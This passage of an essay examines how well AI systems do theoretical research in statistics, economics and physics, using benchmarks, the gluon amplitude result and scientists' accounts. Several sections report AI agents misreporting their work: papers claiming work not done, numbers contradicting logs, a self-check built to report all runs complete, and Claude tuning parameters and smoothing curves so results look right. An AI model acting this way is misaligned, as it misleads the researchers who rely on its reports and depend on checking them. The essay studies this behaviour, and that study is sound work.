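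Much of theoretical statistics also consists of theorems, and some statisticians think AI has already caught up with them at proving these. Po-Ling Loh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, used GPT-5.3 in February 2026 to help prove a minor result. The model called a convex function concave and "proved" the opposite of the inequality she wanted. It needed several tries but saved her perhaps a week. She writes that by May GPT-5.5 made it easy to produce new, mathematically sophisticated papers in days, and that by July GPT-5.6 had cut the time to hours or even minutes.

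That is compatible with GPT-5.5's much less impressive score in the MIT study. An author who wants a paper can choose a problem the model handles well and keep correcting its work, which the MIT test didn't allow.

Other statisticians expect their field to keep more of its work, because proofs are only part of it. *The Statisticians Axioms* (Institute of Mathematical Statistics, 2025) contrasts the abstraction of many pure mathematicians with statisticians' strength in modeling real-world problems with noisy and uneven data.

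For example, suppose a statistician averages a measurement with variance σ² over *n* patients. If the patients are independent, the average has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of patients has a correlation of ρ, perhaps because they all went to the same hospital, the variance is σ²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). With 100 patients and a correlation of just 0.05, the variance is almost six times as large as it would be if the patients were independent, and the margin of error is about 2.4 times as wide.

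Both formulas are theorems, and a good model can derive either one. To know which one applies, the statistician has to find out how the hospital chose the patients. In the MIT test, the premises would already contain that information.

Rakhlin warns academics not to rely on this distinction for long, saying nobody should assume that judgment or the framing of problems will stay beyond AI. The number theorist Ken Ono instead distinguishes theory from application. He told Loh that theoretical research in mathematics would shrink to a small fraction of its current size within three to five years, but that AI can't "solve" some areas of applied science.

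### Economics

Economic theorists also prove theorems, but the theorem is rarely their only goal. Pietro Ortoleva, a theorist at Princeton, explains in Markus' Academy's *AI for Economic Theorists & Mathematicians Mini-Series* (2026) that he and his colleagues mostly build models to illustrate a mechanism. They repeatedly adjust the assumptions and see what they can prove until the two fit together, and AI makes each round faster.

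The earlier example of two competing firms shows why the assumptions matter. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make. If the firms choose how much to produce, the price is 60. Suppose instead that they choose prices, and every customer buys from the cheaper firm. Each firm gains by slightly undercutting the other as long as the price is above 40, so the price falls to 40 and neither makes a profit.

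Lean could verify both derivations, but an economist would still need data, and some judgment about what a model can leave out, to decide whether airlines behave more like the first pair of firms or the second.

Ortoleva and Fedor Sandomirskiy, also a theorist at Princeton, are fairly confident in the proofs and report that the best AI models reliably prove the results of a typical economic model, though not always in a form the author would want to submit. Sandomirskiy also gave OpenAI's Sol Ultra a conjecture that he and his coauthors had worked on for a year. It solved the conjecture in a 15-hour run, after two other leading models had failed.

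They are much less sure about new ideas. Sandomirskiy finds it hard to tell whether AI can be creative in economics because economists' opinions of a model are subjective, so he looked to mathematics for evidence. The same difficulty affects training, because developers can reward an AI for a correct proof, but it's less obvious how they would reward it for a good assumption.

Economics has the weakest measured evidence of the fields in the study. Neither TheoPhysEval nor QFT-Bench covers it, and the number of economics papers was already growing fast before the new agents appeared. The remaining evidence is testimony from experts such as Ortoleva and Sandomirskiy.

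### Physics

There is more evidence about physics than about economics or statistics, and most of it concerns calculation. One example began when the physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve one of the big outstanding problems in his old field, scattering amplitudes. Physicists use these quantities to work out how likely a particle collision is to have a given result. They calculate the amplitudes as a series of corrections, called loops, each usually much harder to calculate than the last.

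Staff at Anthropic asked Claude for a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory that physicists use to develop their methods, and mostly told it to keep going. The run cost between $1,000 and $2,000. On September 1, they sent the result to Lance Dixon, a physicist who had techniques for checking it.

Claude appears to have used known methods throughout, as Woit points out. Von Hippel wasn't surprised that it could follow such a difficult procedure. He wrote on his blog, 4gravitons, that the result shows a lot about what a physicist with a spare $1,000 can now do, but little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

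Dixon's role also shows that physicists can check some long calculations without a formal proof. They often test whether a new formula gives the known answer in a simpler case. This can expose a mistake quickly, though passing doesn't prove that the formula is right in every case.

Woit doubts that formal proof will ever do for fundamental physics what it has done for mathematics. In *Some Notes on AI*, he calls it "generally not relevant" to fundamental physics, except perhaps in some areas of mathematical physics. One difficulty is that physicists often use methods that nobody has fully justified. For example, they may use the sum of the first few terms of a divergent series because it agrees very well with experiment. A proof assistant can't accept that step without a definition of what the series is supposed to approximate.

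Woit still expects AI to outdo people at much of the field's work before long, partly because he has a low opinion of that work. He thinks theorists have devoted a lot of research to increasingly irrelevant calculations. But he doubts the physicist David Kaplan's prediction that agents will replace the best theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study within two to three years.

AI has also begun to work on the missing definitions. A few weeks after its October release, OpenAI announced a rigorous proof that certain quantum field theories exist in four dimensions, including the theory of the force that binds quarks together, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Physicists had used such theories for decades without a proof that they were mathematically well defined. OpenAI left it to a group led by the physicist David Gross to release the details, and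 the group had published nothing when Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* appeared.

A proof like this shows that a theory is consistent rather than true, so it belongs to mathematics as much as to physics. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped train AI models, uses general relativity as an example. The theory predicts that starlight passing near the Sun bends twice as much as in a Newtonian estimate, and astronomers had to observe the eclipse of 1919 to find out which was right.

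The lack of experimental data is a good reason to doubt headlines about AI "solving" physics, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI will score higher on a test like MIT's. Even if AI got nearly all such problems right, physicists would still lack the data to choose between theories of quantum gravity.

John Sous of Yale, who helped re-grade physics benchmarks, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, Schwartz points out that most of science isn't like mathematics, where a researcher can state the problem completely and check the answer with certainty. If both are right, how far physics follows mathematics depends on how much of it physicists can turn into well-defined problems.

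The Carnegie Mellon test suggests what happens when they can't. Specialists from US national laboratories set 15 open problems in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science, and nine AI systems each wrote a paper on every problem. None of the 135 papers met all the specialists' conditions, Inc. Russia reported. About 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, usually because the model described work it hadn't done. Many of the problems required heavy computing as well as theory, so the task differed from MIT's. But a false account of a simulation can go unnoticed until someone reads the logs, whereas a proof assistant would reject a proof with a missing step.

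Physics fields may not all follow mathematics at the same speed. GPT-5.5 scored about twice as high in quantum physics as in general relativity, and the growth in quantum physics papers also sped up about twice as much. The match could be a coincidence. Cosmology is harder to compare because most of the preprint data combine its theorists with observational astronomers.

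## What does solving a stated problem leave out of research?

For every problem in the MIT test, somebody had already chosen the question and written down the assumptions, which can be most of the work in ordinary research.

In *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) divide theoretical research into overlapping phases: setting the agenda, formalizing ideas, proposing conjectures, and solving and verifying results. They admit the framework is imperfect, but it helps show which parts of research the MIT test covers.

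Setting the agenda means deciding which questions are worth asking. Nobody assigned Einstein the problem that led him to special relativity. He noticed that classical mechanics and Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism treated light in contradictory ways. Formalizing means making an idea precise enough to prove things about it, which can take a very long time. Richard Feynman's path integral, which describes a quantum system by combining all the ways something could happen, has shaped modern physics, yet mathematicians still don't have a fully rigorous definition of it. A conjecture is an educated guess at the answer to a precise question. Researchers then have to prove it and check the proof.

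The MIT benchmark mainly tests solving. Each paper supplied the research agenda and the formalized idea, which the screener turned into a question and its premises. The model does some conjecturing, because the question doesn't reveal the answer, and it can check its own steps with the tools. But a judge with an answer key makes the final decision.

The package also reveals that the question has an answer and that the listed assumptions are enough to reach it, which researchers rarely know when they start. Theorists abandon questions that turn out to be hopeless or dull, and those questions seldom become papers, so the test can't include them. OpenAI's agents tried 4,000 open problems without such a guarantee and solved about 9%.

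### The gluon result

In February 2026, four physicists and OpenAI published a result for which people and AI had divided these stages. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, which describes its spin relative to its direction of motion. Physicists had often presumed that if exactly one gluon is minus and the rest are plus, the scattering amplitude is zero at "tree level", the first approximation.

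The usual argument that the amplitude is zero is based on counting. Each of the *n* gluons contributes a polarization vector, and physicists can normally choose these vectors so that the product of any two is zero. A term then vanishes unless each vector is paired with a momentum. At tree level, a term has at most *n* − 2 momenta, too few for the *n* vectors, so every term vanishes.

Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that the convenient choice of vectors fails when the gluons' momenta line up in an arrangement called half-collinear. This requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so the result is about the structure of the theory, and a collider could not measure it directly.

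According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, three of the physicists, Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger, already suspected these amplitudes existed. Guevara had worked out an extremely complicated expression for them. The group gave it to ChatGPT in spring 2025, and "it just fumbled", Strominger said.

The formula grows quickly, from one term for three gluons to two for four, eight for five and 32 for six. In the special case where one gluon decays into all the others, these expressions reduce to a simple product. GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the formula for any number of gluons, and a more powerful internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

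One of their checks used Weinberg's soft theorem, which describes what happens as one gluon's energy falls to zero. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of gluons *i* and *j*. In the smallest case, the three-gluon amplitude is *s*₁₂ and the four-gluon amplitude is (*s*₂₃*s*₄₁ + *s*₁₂*s*₃₄)/2, leaving out some standard factors. As gluon 4's energy falls to zero, the theorem requires the four-gluon amplitude to become the three-gluon amplitude multiplied by (*s*₃₄ + *s*₄₁)/2. The momenta of the three remaining gluons then sum to zero, which makes *s*₂₃ equal to *s*₁₂. Substituting gives *s*₁₂(*s*₄₁ + *s*₃₄)/2, as required. The general formula also passed this test and several others, any of which could have exposed a bad guess.

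| Stage | MIT test | Gluon result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | authors of each paper | Guevara, Skinner and Strominger |
| Formalizing the idea | authors, then the screener | the physicists |
| Conjecturing the answer | tested model | GPT-5.2 Pro, using cases with up to six gluons |
| Solving | tested model | OpenAI's internal model |
| Verifying | AI judge with an answer key | the physicists |

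An MIT-style version of this problem might be to calculate the amplitude in the half-collinear case. Anyone who poses that question has already noticed the loophole in the standard argument, so a model could answer correctly without having to find it.

Alexandru Lupsasca, who had joined OpenAI and invited Strominger to bring a problem, calls this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Strominger told the Harvard Gazette that without the AI, "maybe we'd have figured out a clever trick the next day," or maybe they would never have found it. The formula has been useful to other work, since *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the approach from gluons to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

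### Choosing what to work on

The missing stages matter more for some theorists than for others. Daniel Harlow, a physicist at MIT, told Understanding AI that his work is mostly deciding what to do, and that he is about 95% finished before there is anything to calculate. If that figure is taken literally, a model that did all his calculations instantly would save him about 5% of his time. For a theorist who spends months on one long calculation, it could save most of the time a project takes.

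Matthew Schwartz makes a similar distinction between stages of a doctorate. Second-year students at Harvard get well-defined projects that are sure to succeed, often follow-ups to earlier studies. Later, students have to choose their own direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes realize that the original question was wrong. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 on a project of the second-year kind that he was confident he could do himself. The MIT problems resemble those projects in form, though some are probably much harder.

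By October 2026, Claude could reproduce results from one of Schwartz's papers in about 20 minutes, when the coding alone had taken him weeks. Its choice of questions was less impressive. In one project it produced a mathematically precise model in ecology that experts at first found unremarkable, and a specialist had to reframe the question to find a more promising one, according to NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?*

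Manso doesn't think a high score on his benchmark would make theorists unnecessary. According to La Nación, he said people will still have to come up with good ideas that connect the dots, and that AI may make mistakes on complex problems.

Raju couldn't build a harder version of TheoPhysEval from open research problems because nobody knows the answers. Scientific taste is even harder to test, since there is no answer key for whether a question was worth asking. So the belief that AI lacks scientific taste rests largely on experts' impressions. The experts may be right, but they can't easily say how large the gap is or how fast it is closing.

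People also have to acquire taste somehow. Andreas Karch told Understanding AI that physicists learn concepts by working through enough mechanical problems, and that he doesn't know how students will manage if AI solves those problems for them. Raju isn't taking new doctoral students until he has a better idea of what their futures might look like. If Karch is right, AI could make good judgment scarcer among young theorists just as judgment becomes a larger part of their job.

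### Fifteen open problems from US laboratories

The Carnegie Mellon test gives AI more of the research to do. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists chose a direction and an agent had to carry it through to a finished paper.

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, contributed 15 problems. Each took one or more of their own papers and proposed a follow-up that nobody had published but that would deserve publication if done well. They also stated what the follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 drafted the detailed instructions and grading criteria, and the scientists made 112 edits.

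Each of the nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, the new direction and all the conditions. It could search the web, had no time limit, and got up to five rounds to review and improve its work. About half of the tasks were exploratory, such as finding where a method breaks down, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question. The agents spent more than 1,900 hours in total producing the 135 papers.

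GPT-6 Astra judged each item of every submission four times, and an item passed if at least three verdicts were favorable. The items covered integrity (whether the paper honestly described the work), completeness (whether all the required files were there) and sufficiency (whether the results met the scientist's conditions). A paper was valid only if it passed every item.

None did. On integrity alone, 114 of the 135 failed. Only one paper was complete, and none met all the conditions for sufficiency. The share of individual items passed gives a better idea of how close each agent came:

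| Agent | Papers passing every integrity item (of 15) | Papers passing at least 90% of integrity items | Average share of completeness and sufficiency items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 53% |
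| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 52% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 44% |

Strict grading explains part of the result. A paper with a 98% chance of passing each of 20 items would pass all 20 about two times in three. But strict grading can't explain most of the integrity failures, because 104 papers would still have failed with a pass mark of 90%. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

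Other experiments have found the same weakness. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its researchers inspected.

The completeness failures are less serious. The required records, such as a timestamped plan written before the final runs, were inadequate in 128 papers. A scientist might forgive that if the findings were good, but 83 papers also missed the scientific targets.

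Lee and colleagues report no human attempts, so it's unclear how well people would have done. Nobody had pursued these directions before, so some of the targets may be out of reach.

They also read the records of 64 attempts to see what went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, working from the same faulty schedule, so the program reported 41 out of 41 complete. In 34 attempts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker result when it could have kept trying.

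### Where the scientists and the AI judge disagreed

To test the judge, the researchers gave scientists three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own paper, one each by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They split the scientists' responses into separate criticisms and compared these with the judge's verdicts:

| Question for the scientist | Criticisms | Share the grading items covered | Agreement on those covered |
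|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer point out? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it near the original paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

The percentages are averages over papers. Agreement was lowest on quality and impact, which are the hardest to turn into a list of conditions. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because the paper compared its method with many others. Another scientist objected that the papers didn't tell a story, which no item in the grading criteria could really capture.

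The perfect agreement in the first row is limited evidence. The comparison starts from faults the scientists found, so it can show whether the judge missed any of them but not whether it reported faults that weren't there. The sample also contained nothing by GPT-6 Astra, which was both the judge and the highest scorer.

These results provide little evidence about how well AI can do derivations. The researchers chose only papers whose experiments were computational, so the tasks include simulating laser beams in a plasma, training a model of the forces between atoms and finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. One task, producing a quantum algorithm that scales better, is nearer to theory, but the MIT screener would have excluded most of the others because they rely on simulation.

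The zero out of 135 and the MIT team's 35% therefore measure different abilities. The Carnegie Mellon result is more useful as a warning about long projects, in which an agent has to keep track of what it has done and report it honestly.

### Could models learn the missing parts?

AI has already become better at conjecturing. In 2021, it helped mathematicians narrow a broad idea about knots to one precise conjecture, which people then proved. In the gluon project, models did both the conjecturing and the proving. But in June 2026, Burtsev and colleagues found that most of AI's conjectures were trivial, already known or false, and that experts had to choose which to pursue. That may matter less as proving gets easier, because a model can try to prove a hundred guesses and discard the ones that fail, though it would still need a way to tell which of the proven ones are interesting.

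Honest reporting also seems to be improving. None of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers passed every integrity item, while four of Opus 5.5's did. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers passed every item, as did 11 from GPT-6 Astra, which was released about two months after Sol. Astra may have been lenient toward its own work, but that wouldn't explain Claude's improvement.

Some evidence suggests that models also help with ideas. OpenAI studied 580,000 messages from 1,819 researchers who used a free academic version of ChatGPT, and surveyed 251 scientists. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the participating scientists had used ChatGPT to generate or refine research ideas, and that they estimated coming up with ideas would take about twice as long without it. People who like AI were more likely to take part, and OpenAI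 benefits from a favorable result. Faster brainstorming also may not lead to better questions. Some specialists worry that scientists who take suggestions from the same tools will concentrate on the same popular topics.

The most serious doubt is whether an AI that can solve stated problems can also form new concepts. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* uses the example of James Clerk Maxwell, who replaced separate laws of electricity and magnetism with four equations. Those equations implied that electromagnetic waves could travel through space, which eventually led to radio. The essay argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements could have predicted every measurement perfectly without ever finding radio.

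That argument applies better to systems that only fit data than to reasoning models. A good reasoning model can derive electromagnetic waves from Maxwell's equations, which is the kind of stated problem the MIT benchmark contains. Coming up with the equations is a different task, and Burtsev and colleagues knew of no AI system that had invented a concept on that scale. Very few physicists have either, so this is a demanding test of whether AI can do the work of an ordinary theorist.

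On balance, AI is improving quickly at the skills closest to solving problems, but researchers have hardly measured how well it chooses questions. Burtsev and colleagues suggest a modest first step, in which researchers pick the criteria and AI scans databases and preprints for overlooked connections that meet them.

### If solving gets cheap, checking becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a theorist needs ten hours to work out a derivation and four hours to check one written by AI. At a solve rate of 35%, the theorist has to check nearly three AI solutions on average to find a correct one. That takes more than 11 hours, so doing the derivation by hand would be quicker. At a solve rate of 90%, finding a correct solution takes about four and a half hours. In this simple model, AI saves time only if the checking time divided by the solving time is less than the solve rate. For GPT-5.5, checking a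 solution would have to take less than 35% of the solving time.

Schwartz's project with Claude shows how much time checking can take. Claude had a professional-looking 20-page draft by the end of the third day. When Schwartz read it properly, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match. Later, it dropped a source of uncertainty that it considered too large and smoothed a curve to make it look nicer. The central formula was also wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without modifying it. Fixing this took one prompt, but Schwartz needed hours to establish that the formula was the problem. The whole paper took two weeks, compared with the usual year.

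AI can do some of the checking. GPT and Gemini caught some of Claude's mistakes, though in a few places all three models missed the same terms. Models have improved a lot since then, and GPT-6 Astra has found errors in experts' own solutions to TheoPhysEval problems. But a checker can miss the same mistakes as the author. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, cites audits in which automated reviewers were too generous to AI-written papers. It also describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Asking for honesty in the prompt wasn't enough, and the agent's claims matched its verified results only after its developers built compulsory checks into the system.

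In many fields, even a correct derivation still has to be tested. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving nearly seven hours a week, but about 41% of the 637 respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when research speeds up. If a group comes up with ten hypotheses a month and tests eight, its backlog grows by two a month. If AI raises the number of hypotheses by half and tests by a quarter, the group comes up with 15 and tests ten. It does more science than before, but its backlog grows by five a month. The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, so it can't show how many are in this position, but it suggests that testing hasn't sped up as much as coming up with ideas.

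Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins whose structures nobody had solved. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* found that studies of those proteins then increased by 16% to 25% compared with studies of proteins whose structures were already known. But there was no clear increase in experiments testing whether small molecules bind to them, an early step in finding drugs. One explanation is that biologists first have to establish whether a protein matters in a disease, and they can't do that from its shape alone.

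This bottleneck will probably slow some fields much more than others, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests. A probabilist can check a proof in Lean, but a cosmologist may have to wait years for a telescope, however many correct derivations AI supplies.

An AI can propose thousands of ideas, but a laboratory has time to test only a few, so the choice of question also becomes more important. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, said the main constraint was beginning to shift from running experiments to deciding which ones to run.
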